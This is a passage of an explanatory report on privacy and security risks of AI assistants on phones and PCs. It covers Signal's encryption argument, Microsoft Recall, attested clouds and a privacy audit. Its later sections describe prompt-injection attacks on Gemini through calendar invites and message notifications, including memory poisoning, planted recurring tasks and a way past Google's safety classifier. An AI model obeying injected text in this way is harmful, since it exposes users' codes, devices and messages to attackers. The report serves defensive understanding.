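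- Turn off "Automatically sign in to 1Password in the browser" in the extension's security settings.
- Lock the extension when leaving the device or browsing untrusted content. A shorter automatic lock time also helps.
- Require confirmation before the extension fills in sensitive details. For logins this is optional, and some users may want it for extra assurance.
- In organisations, decide whether staff may use automatic sign-in at all.

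Users have to make these choices themselves. The lock is the strongest option because it works no matter what the assistant has read, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need a login.

In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that its Passwords app would be able to replace weak and compromised passwords "with just a tap". The app uses Apple Intelligence and Safari to go through a website, sign in and set a strong new password. Apple scheduled the feature for the autumn with iOS 27, and it works only for eligible accounts. According to MacRumors' *Apple Passwords Can Now Automatically Fix Weak and Compromised Passwords* (2026), the whole process runs in the background.

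This could make many people safer, because warnings about a stolen password help only if the user then changes it. However, software acting for the user also reads web pages while it can change the login. The user starts the task with a tap but may not watch what follows. Apple's announcement does not explain whether the AI model ever handles the old or new password, or what happens if a website interrupts the process.

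In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how an app could require the user's approval, or a fingerprint or face check, before Siri AI does something irreversible. An Apple engineer replied that the session covered a different subject and suggested asking in the main forums.

### The secrets on the example phone

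If the assistant on the example phone can read both the screen and notifications, it and the AI keyboard have the following access to the owner's secrets.

| Secret | AI keyboard | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bank password, typed by hand | iPhone: no, if the app marks the field; Android: yes | Sees dots, unless the owner reveals the password |
| Bank password, filled in by a password manager | No | Sees dots, but may be able to trigger the filling |
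| Card number in an ordinary field | Yes | Yes, unless the app blocks screen capture |
| Bank's code in a notification | No | Hidden from most apps since Android 15 |
| Bank's code in the open chat list | Only if the owner types or pastes it | Yes |
| Password a friend sent in a chat | Only if the owner types or pastes it into an ordinary field | Yes |

Android's three-hour delay for text messages does not apply to the bank's code because it arrived through WhatsApp. Hiding the code in the notification protects it only until the owner opens WhatsApp and asks the assistant about the stranger's enquiry while the chat list is on the screen, which can expose the code.

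Banks ask for a code as well as a password so that a thief who steals one still can't log in. An assistant that could read the code in the owner's messages and use an unlocked password manager could enter both, even if it never saw the password. If the owner had to approve each login before the manager filled in the password, reading the code would not be enough.

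## Does an assistant that reads chats undo end-to-end encryption?

WhatsApp's encryption protects the bank's code until it reaches the example phone. An assistant with access to the screen can then read the code when the owner opens the chat list. The nonprofit that runs the encrypted messaging app Signal argues that such assistants make the encryption close to irrelevant. The companies that build them reply that the text stays private because the model runs either on the device or on servers that nobody can look into.

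### What the encryption covers

End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries a message, and anyone who breaks into its servers, from reading it, because only the devices in the conversation hold the keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that this protects data even from sophisticated state-sponsored attackers and can also keep it from governments and police.

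The protection stops at the sender's and recipient's devices, where the app has to decrypt the message to display it. Spyware can read it there, and so can someone who picks up an unlocked phone. Developers of encrypted apps have always depended on the operating system to keep other software away from the decrypted text.

An assistant built into the operating system is a different kind of exception because the owner has usually chosen to use it, it may read messages every day, and it can treat text from a stranger as an instruction.

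### Whittaker's argument

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has made the case against such assistants in a series of talks and interviews since 2025. It has four steps:

1. An assistant that carries out tasks for someone needs access to many of that person's apps.
2. The operating system provides the access, so the assistant can read messages after the messaging app has decrypted them.
3. The assistant gathers the readable text in its context window, the material a model has in front of it while it works.
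4. Anyone who hijacks the assistant can reach that text without breaking the encryption.

Her usual example is a restaurant booking. In Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), a record of a session at a UN conference in Geneva, she says the assistant would need the calendar to find a free evening, a credit card to book, a browser to search, and the contacts and messages to tell friends. She calls this root access, the permission to do anything on a computer, but acknowledges that she uses the term loosely and that many agents do not technically have it.

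Whittaker calls the outcome "breaking the blood-brain barrier", after the filter that keeps harmful substances in the blood out of the brain. The brain stands for the application, where Signal can guarantee privacy, and the assistant extends the operating system's reach into it. In January 2026 she told Bloomberg that "our encryption no longer matters" if an attacker only has to hijack the context window, according to The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*. She thinks prompt injection is the most likely first way in.

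Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wanted what. By June 2026, Signal's Meredith Whittaker had replied that an assistant with that access to Signal "would constitute a kind of a backdoor", according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*.

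The strength of the argument depends a good deal on the product. The assistant she describes can access the whole device, whereas Gemini controls only selected apps and, when EFF reviewed it, could not by default read notifications or secure chats. If the owner never grants that access, a hijacked assistant poses little risk to their Signal messages. But companies have a commercial incentive to seek it, because an assistant that cannot read messages cannot arrange dinner with friends.

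End-to-end encryption still matters when an assistant can read chats. A hijacked assistant exposes the chats on one person's device. Without the encryption, an intruder at the messaging company could read everyone's chats, and a government could demand them all from a single firm. But with the assistant, an attacker may no longer need to plant malware on the phone or get hold of it. If one flaw affects an assistant on hundreds of millions of phones, an attacker could try to exploit it on many of them for little more than the cost of sending the messages.

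In a Geneva interview with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, Whittaker said she objected mainly to how companies were implementing agents rather than to the concept, according to Digital Watch's summary. She also argued that AI companies release agents before anyone has secured them because they need to find a profitable use for very expensive systems.

Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari presented a set of demands at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference, in December 2025. The talk's abstract, CCC's *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025), has four:

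- Developers should have an officially supported way to mark an app as sensitive, and AI agents should have no access to such apps unless someone allows it.
- Users should be able to grant or refuse an AI access to each app separately.
- Companies should explain in ordinary language what data their agents read, how they use it and how they protect it.
- The law should protect researchers who look for flaws in these systems.

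Internet Safety Labs, a nonprofit that tests the safety of digital products, summarised the remedies in the talk as "band-aids", because the speakers saw no obvious solution to the underlying problem. Its list includes a call to stop reckless deployment. Whittaker had also asked in Geneva for open implementations, so that researchers could examine an agent's code.

### Microsoft Recall

Signal's strongest evidence for these demands is Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images in a searchable database. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a kind of photographic memory for a PC. Recall captured whatever was on the screen, including chats that Signal had just decrypted, without needing to attack any messaging app.

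The security researcher Alexander Hagenah soon showed that the first version of Recall kept its database unencrypted, and published a tool, TotalRecall, that extracted the contents. Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024 and rebuilt it. In the new design, Windows encrypts the screenshots and keeps the keys in an enclave, a compartment that the processor isolates from the rest of the system. The user has to unlock Recall with Windows Hello, which checks a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Microsoft also made Recall opt-in, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, and relaunched it in April 2025.

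Signal did not think this was enough. A month later it began blocking screenshots of its Windows app, as its blog post *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explained. Microsoft gave app developers no setting to block only Recall, so Signal used a flag that film and television services use to prevent copying. Any screenshot of Signal's window on Windows 11 now comes out blank.

Some screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired sight may not work with the block, so Signal lets users turn it off after a warning. Microsoft had already excluded private browsing windows from Recall by default, and jlund argues that private messages deserve at least the same treatment. In the same post, jlund writes that Signal will stop supporting any platform that no longer allows it to protect its users. Developers who want to hide a screen from Android 17's on-device AI face the same trade-off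 between privacy and accessibility.

Hagenah then tested the redesigned Recall and reported a new problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. He found the encryption sound and called the enclave "rock solid". But to show the user a timeline, Recall passes decrypted screenshots to an ordinary program outside the enclave, and Windows does not isolate that program from other software running under the same account. Once the user had unlocked Recall, Hagenah's new tool could collect these screenshots, the text recognised in them and related metadata without administrator rights. He also found that software could extract some screenshots, read some metadata and delete Recall's data without a Windows Hello check, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

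Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that Recall was working as its documented security design intended. In a statement quoted in Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*, the company said that the tool did not "represent a bypass of a security boundary". Hagenah replied, according to PC Gamer, that "the trust boundary ends too early".

Microsoft has a point, because Windows has long let programs under one account interact, and malware running there could take its own screenshots. But that malware would capture only what appeared after it arrived, whereas Recall may hold weeks of earlier, searchable activity. Microsoft had also said that Recall's design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's authentication, which is close to what Hagenah's tool did.

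Microsoft seems to have lost confidence in Recall. Early in 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company thought Recall had failed in its existing form and might rework or rename it. In October, journalists found Microsoft testing a separate app called Project Pantheon, or Context Vault, which users would have to install from the Microsoft Store. It saves only what the user selects and takes no automatic screenshots, according to Huculak (2026), *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, and TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. A user would have to add a Signal message to the vault deliberately. Recall was still part of Windows 11 at that point.

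OpenAI has added an optional feature called Computer History to ChatGPT on the Mac, which lets the assistant remember what someone does on the computer. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* compares the feature to Recall.

### Exposed Clawdbot installations

The clearest case of an AI agent exposing Signal accounts involves Clawdbot, an open-source agent that people run themselves and can connect to messaging services, including Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack. CyberInsider reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of Clawdbot control panels reachable over the public internet. Some required no password and gave access to full conversation histories, credentials for other services and functions for running commands.

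In one of the worst cases, the panel contained the credentials for linking a new device to the operator's Signal account. Signal lets people read their messages on a second device, such as a laptop, but linking one normally requires the account holder's phone. Anyone who found the panel could have linked their own device and read the messages in plain text. The encryption would still have worked correctly, but Signal would have treated the stranger's device as one of the operator's.

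O'Reilly traced many of the exposures to configuration. The software trusted connections that appeared to come from the same computer, and some common server set-ups made connections from the internet appear that way too. Requiring a login would have kept out most casual visitors, but O'Reilly points out that a single system holding so many credentials and conversations would still be an attractive target.

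This supports Whittaker's claim that agents gather readable text and powerful credentials in one place. It is weaker evidence about assistants from Apple or Google, whose users do not run their own servers. The panels were open, so nobody had to hijack the agent. CyberInsider mentions no victim whose messages a stranger read.

### The other person in the chat

People may not know that an assistant on someone else's device is reading their messages. A Signal user can turn on every protection the app offers and still be writing to someone whose phone passes the messages to an AI model. Signal's block on Recall covers only the computer it runs on. According to Signal's *Screen Security* help page, the setting cannot stop someone else from taking a screenshot on their own device. In a group chat, any member can give an assistant access to everyone's messages.

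Green gives an example in a Cryptography Engineering post (2026) published the day after Apple announced Siri AI. A user asks an agent to organise a business dinner for six. One guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn, which the agent needs to know and can learn from old messages. In the same messages, Mike has confided that he is having an affair. The agent can see both facts, and the user has to hope that it uses only the allergy in its restaurant search. If the agent stores useful facts to avoid rereading messages, it may also store the affair and keep it long after both friends have forgotten the conversation.

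Mike agreed to tell a friend, but not the friend's software or the company that supplies it. Damus, which makes a social networking app, raises the same complaint in its post *I TRUST YOU BUT YOUR AI AGENT IS A SNITCH* and asks whether friends even know that an AI is involved. Often they cannot. When WhatsApp launched message summaries in 2025, it promoted their invisibility to others in the chat as a privacy benefit. This protects the user who asks for a summary, but it also keeps the people who wrote the messages from finding out.

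A friend could always show Mike's message to anyone, but would have to decide to share that message. A device owner who switches on an assistant decides once, usually without thinking of Mike. Chung and Badhe draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. In Chung and Badhe's method, owning the device does not by itself justify every flow of information through it.

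Asking the owner for permission more often would not solve this, because the secret at stake is someone else's. Meeting the demand that agents have no access to sensitive apps by default would help Mike more, although his friend could still change the setting.

### On-device models and attested clouds

Companies defend their assistants partly by pointing to the user's choice. According to Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, Meta says its AI features work only when people decide to use them, and its assistant cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it. This design limits what the assistant sees, as long as it stays the same.

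The main response to this concern is that Apple and Google both supply small models that run on the phone, which keeps chats off the company's servers. Running locally does not make an assistant safe, though. Recall, for example, is a security risk even though Microsoft says it neither stores nor analyses the snapshots in the cloud. Signal also says in its blog post that a local model with enough permissions could still scan a person's files and build a profile for targeted advertising.

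For models too large for a phone, companies have built attested clouds. Apple introduced the best-known one, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 and set five requirements for it:

- The servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards.
- Technical measures enforce the guarantees, so that they do not rest on company policy.
- Apple's own staff have no special access that would get round the protections, even to deal with an outage.
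- An attacker cannot single out one person's data without attacking the system as a whole.
- Outside researchers can check that the software on the servers is the software Apple has published.

The phone encrypts each request so that only servers that have proved they run approved software can open it. This is stronger than the promises in an ordinary privacy policy, because users do not have to take the company's word for what the server does with a draft or a chat. Users must still trust the hardware that produces the proof and whoever inspects the published software.

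Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own hardware until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google's data centres because Siri AI relies partly on Google's Gemini models. Green finds the details "a bit vague". As he understands it, Apple will rely mainly on Google's existing confidential computing technology and add a layer of its own to control which models run. He leaves open whether this would keep out a state-backed hacking group, but thinks it is probably good enough to stop Apple and Google from reading people's data.

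Meta and Google have their own versions. WhatsApp's summaries and Writing Help run on Private Processing, which WhatsApp says produces the text without Meta or WhatsApp seeing the messages or the result. Google's Private AI Compute runs the larger Gemini models for features on Android phones.

Outside examination of these systems has been narrower than their marketing might suggest. An independent auditor has examined Private Cloud Compute, but only Apple's controls over provisioning (preparing servers for use). According to Chung and Badhe, that examination does not show how the AI service itself behaves. Apple also lets researchers inspect the server software in a virtual environment, which is unusual and useful, but this access is no substitute for completed tests.

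The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed specific parts of Google's Private AI Compute in 2025. Its findings included a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which might have let an attacker work out who had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would obscure the timing pattern.

The rule against keeping data has also become harder to apply. In a longer exchange, a model works faster if it can store its intermediate calculations between turns. Private Cloud Compute now allows this in encrypted form, and its servers cannot read the stored data between turns without keys from the user's device. That seems a reasonable compromise, but data derived from the conversation still persists for a time, and Chung and Badhe think an auditor should list it.

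### An audit of four components

Chung and Badhe tried in 2026 to measure how far published evidence supports such privacy claims. They examined four components: the on-device text model that Apple opened to app developers in 2025, a single request to Private Cloud Compute, the Android service that gives apps access to Gemini Nano, and Recall's system of snapshots and search. They began from six ways in which an assistant can fail at privacy, which are easy to picture on the example phone:

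- The assistant reads more than the task requires, such as the bank's message when the owner asked about the stranger's.
- Information from one part of life affects another, so that a friend's confidence colours an email to a colleague.
- The assistant infers something sensitive that nobody wrote down, perhaps an illness, from appointments and pharmacy messages.
- A summary or a remembered fact outlives the task, or the message it came from.
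- The assistant takes an action that discloses something, for example by including the bank's code in a reply.
- An update changes what the assistant can reach or keep after someone has reviewed it.

Chung and Badhe then scored each component on five dimensions, from 0 to 3. A score of 0 requires evidence that an important control is missing. General rules or settings earn a 1, and a control designed for the feature can earn a 2. A 3 requires the company to enforce the control, test it against cases where it should refuse, and test it again after updates. Chung and Badhe recorded the result as undetermined when the documents did not settle an important point.

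| Component | Access to data | Limits on combining and inferring | Memory and deletion | Actions and outside routes | Accountability and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android's Gemini Nano service | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

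No component scored 3 on any dimension. All four scored only 1 for access to data, because their documents describe broad boundaries, such as which app or account may make a request, and not what a particular task needs. None could be scored on actions and outside routes, the dimension closest to Whittaker's concern, because the documents do not make clear whether users receive proper notice when an assistant uses a tool or sends data elsewhere.

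These scores rate the public evidence for each system's protections, so a low score means that the evidence is thin, and the actual protection may be better or worse. Chung and Badhe worked entirely from documents. A 3 requires test results of a kind that companies had not published, so the method could hardly have produced one. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical rows even though Private Cloud Compute promises to keep nothing and Recall exists to keep screenshots. Recall earned its 2 for memory because Microsoft documents what it stores and for how long.

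The study also did not cover Google's Private AI Compute or any complete assistant, such as Siri AI or Gemini. Its profile of Apple's on-device model describes the 2025 version, before Apple let developers connect it to cloud models. To check the scoring, one of the two researchers and a colleague separately rated the same four components on five dimensions and agreed on 19 of 20 results. Chung and Badhe draw no conclusion about reliability from this, because all four components had the same result in three of the dimensions.

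The two researchers and the colleague all work at Google, and they were assessing a Google product alongside its competitors'. The one disagreement was about that product, and they settled it by choosing the less favourable result. This is somewhat reassuring, though an outside team would be a better judge.

Private Cloud Compute handles a request only after the phone has assembled it. Its protections can limit who reads the request and how long the servers keep it, but they cannot show that the phone included only what the task needed. If the phone puts a code from the user's bank and a message from a stranger into one request, the servers will protect both, whether or not the task needed them.

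### What the reply answers

One of Signal's two worries is that the company running the assistant, or someone who breaks into its servers, could read private chats. Attested clouds are a serious answer to this because they make it much harder for Apple, Google or Meta to read what people send, and outsiders can at least partly check the protections. They are a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise paste a chat into an ordinary chatbot. How fully they resolve the worry will depend on audits that go beyond provisioning and on how clearly Apple explains the part that now runs in Google's data centres.

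Whittaker's other worry is a hijacked assistant, and the cloud's privacy protections do almost nothing to prevent that. Suppose the owner of the example phone asks for a summary and the model follows the stranger's hidden sentence. The request travels encrypted to an attested server, which processes it, deletes it and returns an answer that only the phone can read. If the answer directs the phone to send the bank's code to the stranger, and nothing on the phone blocks it, the stranger gets the code even though all five requirements have held and nobody at Apple or Google has seen it.

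Green makes the same distinction. He believes private inference probably protects data from the company that runs the model, as claimed, and calls that company "a very small piece" of the problem once an agent can act. An assistant that only summarises has no way to pass on what it reads, but once it can search the web or write to people, privacy depends on its judgement. In his example, a private model looking for a restaurant sends thirty facts about the dinner guests to a more powerful public model. The search company then learns what the encryption kept from it, without any attack.

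A reader replied to Green, without giving sources, that Siri AI's models have no direct access to the internet and draw general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains. If this is true, Apple has closed off the leak through search queries, but Siri AI can still send messages and use other apps.

Green also considers that an agent able to read everything and send reports could look for evidence of crimes, and that a company might build this in by choice or under legal pressure from a government. In 2021, Apple proposed checking users' photos for images of child sexual abuse, but later dropped the plan. Attestation can prove which program a server runs, but not whether that program serves the user.

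Excluding an app from what the assistant can read protects the app from both dangers, at least on the phone where the exclusion applies, which is why Signal asks for exclusion by default. If people open their chats to an assistant, encryption still prevents the network and the messaging company from reading them. A stranger might be able to read them, depending on what a received message can make the assistant do.

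## How can a received message take control of an assistant?

A received message can take control of an assistant if the model follows an instruction in the message and has a tool that can carry it out. Researchers have publicly demonstrated this twice against Google's Gemini, first with calendar invitations and emails and then with notifications from chat apps. Google has since blocked both sets of attacks, and there is no evidence that criminals used either.

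### Four links

For the stranger's message to control the assistant on the example phone, four things have to happen:

1. The message arrives on the phone.
2. Its text enters the assistant's context, along with whatever else the assistant is reading.
3. The model treats the hidden sentence as an instruction.
4. A tool connected to the assistant, such as one that sends replies or opens web pages, carries out the instruction.

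The owner does nothing at the first link, because the phone accepts messages from anyone who has the number. The owner usually triggers the second by asking what the new messages say. The third happens inside the model, where the owner can't see it. At the fourth, some assistants ask for confirmation before acting, which gives the owner a chance to notice the attack. The attack is zero-click if software reads the message on its own and the tool acts without asking.

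Breaking any link in this chain stops the attack. An assistant that can't read notifications or the screen never receives the stranger's message, and one without tools can at worst mislead the owner.

Assistants that operate other apps may go through the chain many times during one task. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of such agents on Android, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent reads the screen, decides what to do next, and taps or types. Each time it reads the screen, the agent can take in untrusted text and may mistake it for part of its task. A message that appears halfway through a shopping task could therefore make the task go wrong.

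Messages are a particularly good way to deliver an injected instruction. The attacker can choose the victim and needs only a phone number or an email address, whereas an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page has to wait for an assistant to open that page. The victim will probably ask the assistant about new messages before long.

Apple postponed a more personal version of Siri in March 2025. Willison guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that security was part of the reason, because emails and texts from strangers would reach an assistant with access to private data and tools.

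### Calendar invitations and email

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They delivered instructions through calendar invitation titles, email subject lines and shared documents. When the user asked about the week's events, Gemini fetched the invitation titles, including the instructions. All the accounts belonged to the researchers, who work at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach.

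The attack worked partly because of how Gemini divides its work. A coordinating model receives the user's request and passes tasks to specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home, which controls household devices. Google had tried to keep these agents apart by letting only the coordinating model start an agent and showing it only what the agent returned. But the calendar agent returned the list of events, including the title the attacker had written, so that text reached the model that controlled all the other agents.

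In most of the demonstrations, the harmful action followed an ordinary reply from the user, such as thanking Gemini for the list. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. The user has to send the reply, but many people send replies like it several times a day.

They group the threats into five classes and rate the risk of each effect.

| Class of threat | What the injected text does | Effects, with risk rating |
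|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers during one conversation | Phishing (very high), abusive language (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Leaves a false entry in what Gemini remembers about the user | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different Gemini agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
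| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps, on Android only | Streaming video of the user through Zoom, stealing emails, spreading a worm (all critical); stealing meeting details (very high); locating the user (high); downloading a file (medium) |

The researchers' evidence is stronger for some of their 14 attack scenarios than for others. They did not repeat the disinformation attack, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already demonstrated it. They say attackers could build the worm, which would email itself to the victim's contacts, from the method for stealing emails. That method sent out the subject of one email, and the equivalent attack on the calendar sent out the titles of six meetings. A "critical" rating is therefore based on what an attacker might obtain, which is more than the researchers obtained in their demonstrations.

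Nassi and colleagues rated the risks by adapting a cybersecurity standard that carmakers use. They scored each threat's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3 covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. A typical attack needed a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day's work. By their criteria, this averages 2.5, which is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

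The paper rates four of the fourteen threats as critical, two as very high and four as high. It gives the share rated high or above as 73%, but ten out of fourteen is 71%.

They then estimated how much the risk would fall under a combination of safeguards that included stricter separation between agents, a limit on how many agents one request can start, and user confirmation when outside data is involved. Nassi and colleagues judged that an attacker would then need real expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. They therefore no longer rated any threat above medium.

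They did not test this judgement. The new average was about 1.17, just under 1.2, where the "unlikely" range ends. One more point on one of the six factors would have moved the most serious threats back to "high".

The researchers reported the findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a statement supplied for the paper on 26 June, Google said it had begun requiring the user's explicit approval for risky operations, such as controlling devices or working across apps. It had also improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and added a classifier model that tries to recognise malicious instructions. Google reran the researchers' attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held.

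### Notifications from messaging apps

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (3 June 2026) describes how Or Yair, one of the three researchers, then looked for a way past the new defences. He turned from the calendar to Utilities, the Google component that lets Gemini read and answer notifications on Android. Gemini could treat a notification's text as an instruction, so an attacker only had to make a notification appear on the phone.

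Texts and messages from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger could all do this. Yair calls the range of possible entry points "effectively infinite". The attack did not require a malicious app on the phone. End-to-end encryption did not prevent it, because the attacker sent the message and the phone had already decrypted it.

The simplest effect was to change what Gemini told its user. Yair made it announce a fake WhatsApp message in which a manager asked for research documents. The attacker did not need to know whom the victim trusted, because Gemini could attach the fake message to a real name from the other notifications. If someone had sent an attack message like Yair's to the example phone, Gemini might have read out a fake request from a friend along with the bank's genuine code.

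People tend to ask an assistant to read notifications aloud when they cannot hold the phone, such as while driving. A driver hears a familiar assistant report a message from a familiar person and cannot easily check it against the screen. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* identifies hands-free use as the main concern. A voice assistant is also easier to exploit because it opens the microphone after asking a question, which prompts the user to answer.

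Making Gemini act was harder. The defences Google had added after the first disclosure initially worked, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried the earlier method. Yair eventually got past them by leading the security check to register consent that the user had not knowingly given. SafeBreach then reproduced most of the earlier effects:

- Gemini controlled household devices, including windows, a boiler and lights.
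- It opened web addresses, which could reveal the user's approximate location or download a file.
- It made the phone join a Zoom meeting and stream live video.

SafeBreach reported the flaws to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had mitigated them. SafeBreach published the details more than six months later.

The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack, and reports that SafeBreach does not list a CVE number, the identifier that a public catalogue assigns to a known software flaw. Google fixed the flaw on its own servers, so users did not have to install an update. The attack could not work on iPhones or the web, where Utilities is unavailable. Android users can also stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting Utilities in its settings.

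SafeBreach concludes that attackers can carry out such injections "reliably". Its recorded demonstrations show that the chain could be completed on a real phone, but it does not give a success rate.

### Effects that outlast the conversation

An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the conversation in which the assistant read it. An attacker can do more damage by changing something the assistant will use again.

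One target is the assistant's memory. Gemini can save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations, so if an attacker adds a false fact, Gemini may rely on it long after the user has deleted the original message. Rehberger had already poisoned the memory of Gemini's web app. Nassi, Cohen and Yair did not manage to do this with their calendar attack, and Yair suspected that Google guarded this feature more strictly. The notification attack succeeded, and in the demonstration Gemini permanently recorded that its user's name was Danny.

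A wrong name is harmless, but the entry could have been an instruction or a false preference. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a memory that tells Gemini always to recommend a particular investment. Gemini's memory is also tied to the user's Google account, so a message received on a phone could affect what Gemini says on their tablet, computer or smart speaker.

Yair also made Gemini create a recurring task that read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. This is arguably more serious than the false name, because new messages would enter Gemini's context without the user asking about them, so one successful attack could enable later ones. Google's improved classifier should make such a task harder to plant, but blocking new injections would not necessarily remove a task or memory that an attacker had already created.

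Attackers can also leave the text where the assistant will come across it again. A calendar invitation stays in the calendar until someone removes it, and its title may re-enter the assistant's context whenever the user asks about that day. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, a security alert from the University of Hong Kong, describes a separate flaw in which dormant text in an ordinary invitation gave an attacker access to private meeting data and allowed deceptive events to be created.

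A user could spot a strange invitation in their calendar and delete it, but a false memory is harder to find because the user would have to think to check what the assistant has saved.

### Summaries that nobody requests

Both attacks on Gemini depended on the user asking about events or messages. Nassi and colleagues warned that automatic summaries would remove this step, so a stranger's text would reach a model without the user doing anything. Their example was Apple Intelligence, which uses a language model to summarise notifications when messages come in.

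In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a post from Google's generative AI security team, Gavish (2026) notes that an injection may work without any direct input from the user.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a zero-click prompt injection on a phone. EchoLeak, the best-known attack described as zero-click, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. AppleInsider reported that RSAC Research manipulated Apple's on-device model in 76 of 100 tests, but the researchers were testing the model Apple makes available to other companies' apps, not the phone's own summaries of received messages.

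The closest case on a phone involved a conventional software flaw. Google Messages transcribes incoming audio messages before the user opens them, so the phone automatically decodes sound files from strangers. Project Zero (2026), a security research team at Google, found a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder that an attacker could exploit this way on a Pixel 9. Combined with a second flaw, it gave control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google fixed both flaws on Pixel phones in January 2026, 82 days after Project Zero made the decoder flaw public.

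That attack corrupted the phone's memory rather than manipulating a model. It is relevant because an AI feature had exposed the decoder to strangers. Few ordinary messages would contain Dolby audio, but the phone was ready to decode it anyway. Project Zero notes that features for searching and understanding messages often need to process attachments before anyone opens them, which lets attackers reach more software without the user's help.

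A zero-click injection through summaries would probably do less damage at first than the Gemini attacks, because a model that only writes summaries has no tools. The model might turn a stranger's text into a convincing bank alert, but it could not send the bank's code to anyone unless something else acted on the summary, such as an assistant with tools that later read it as background for another task. The risk would increase considerably if companies let the model that reads incoming messages also answer them.

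### How serious were the flaws?

Nassi and colleagues rated most of these attacks as very likely. But Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, said that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare" and that malicious hackers had not exploited these flaws, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

Both could be right. The researchers' likelihood score measures how easily someone could carry out an attack, not how many people want to. A burglar might find a smart window useful, but most burglars have simpler ways in. Wen was describing what Google had seen by August 2025, which outsiders cannot easily check because the attacks ran through Google's systems. Low use so far is also a poor guide to how often criminals will use the method once they find it worthwhile.

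In its statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical". That is hard to defend, because the researchers had run attacks against Gemini's public products and recorded them on video. In the longer version of its reply, Google also credited them with helping it to "shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google may have meant only that nobody had harmed a real user. Rehberger, who was not involved in the research, told Wired that the attacks might take a hacker some effort but showed how serious the problem was.

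Wen also said that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. This objection is more substantial, because under a stricter setting a stranger's invitation would not appear automatically. The researchers replied that they had carried out some of the attacks through email subjects or document titles. They also point out in the paper that the attacker might be a colleague, boss or spouse, whose invitations the calendar may already accept.

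The argument about calendar settings doesn't apply to the notification attack, which works only if the owner has let Gemini read notifications. Gemini could not do this by default when EFF reviewed it, but everyone who uses Gemini to hear their messages in the car has given it that access.

Nassi and colleagues went further than their evidence when they wrote that applications built on language models were more susceptible to injection than to traditional exploits of memory errors. Project Zero's work allows a rough comparison. Its exploits for the two Pixel flaws took about eleven person-weeks to write, in addition to the time spent finding the flaws, and they gave an attacker control of the phone without any action by the owner. Nassi's group estimated that its Gemini attacks took less than a day to prepare, but they needed the owner's participation and gave an attacker access only to what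 Gemini could reach.

The second disclosure also casts doubt on the estimate of the risk remaining after fixes. Nassi and colleagues had assumed that beating their proposed safeguards would take months and a cluster of processors. Google did not deploy exactly that combination of safeguards, so the estimate was never tested directly. Still, Yair found a way past Google's actual defences by trial and error, and reported it less than eight weeks after Google's June statement.

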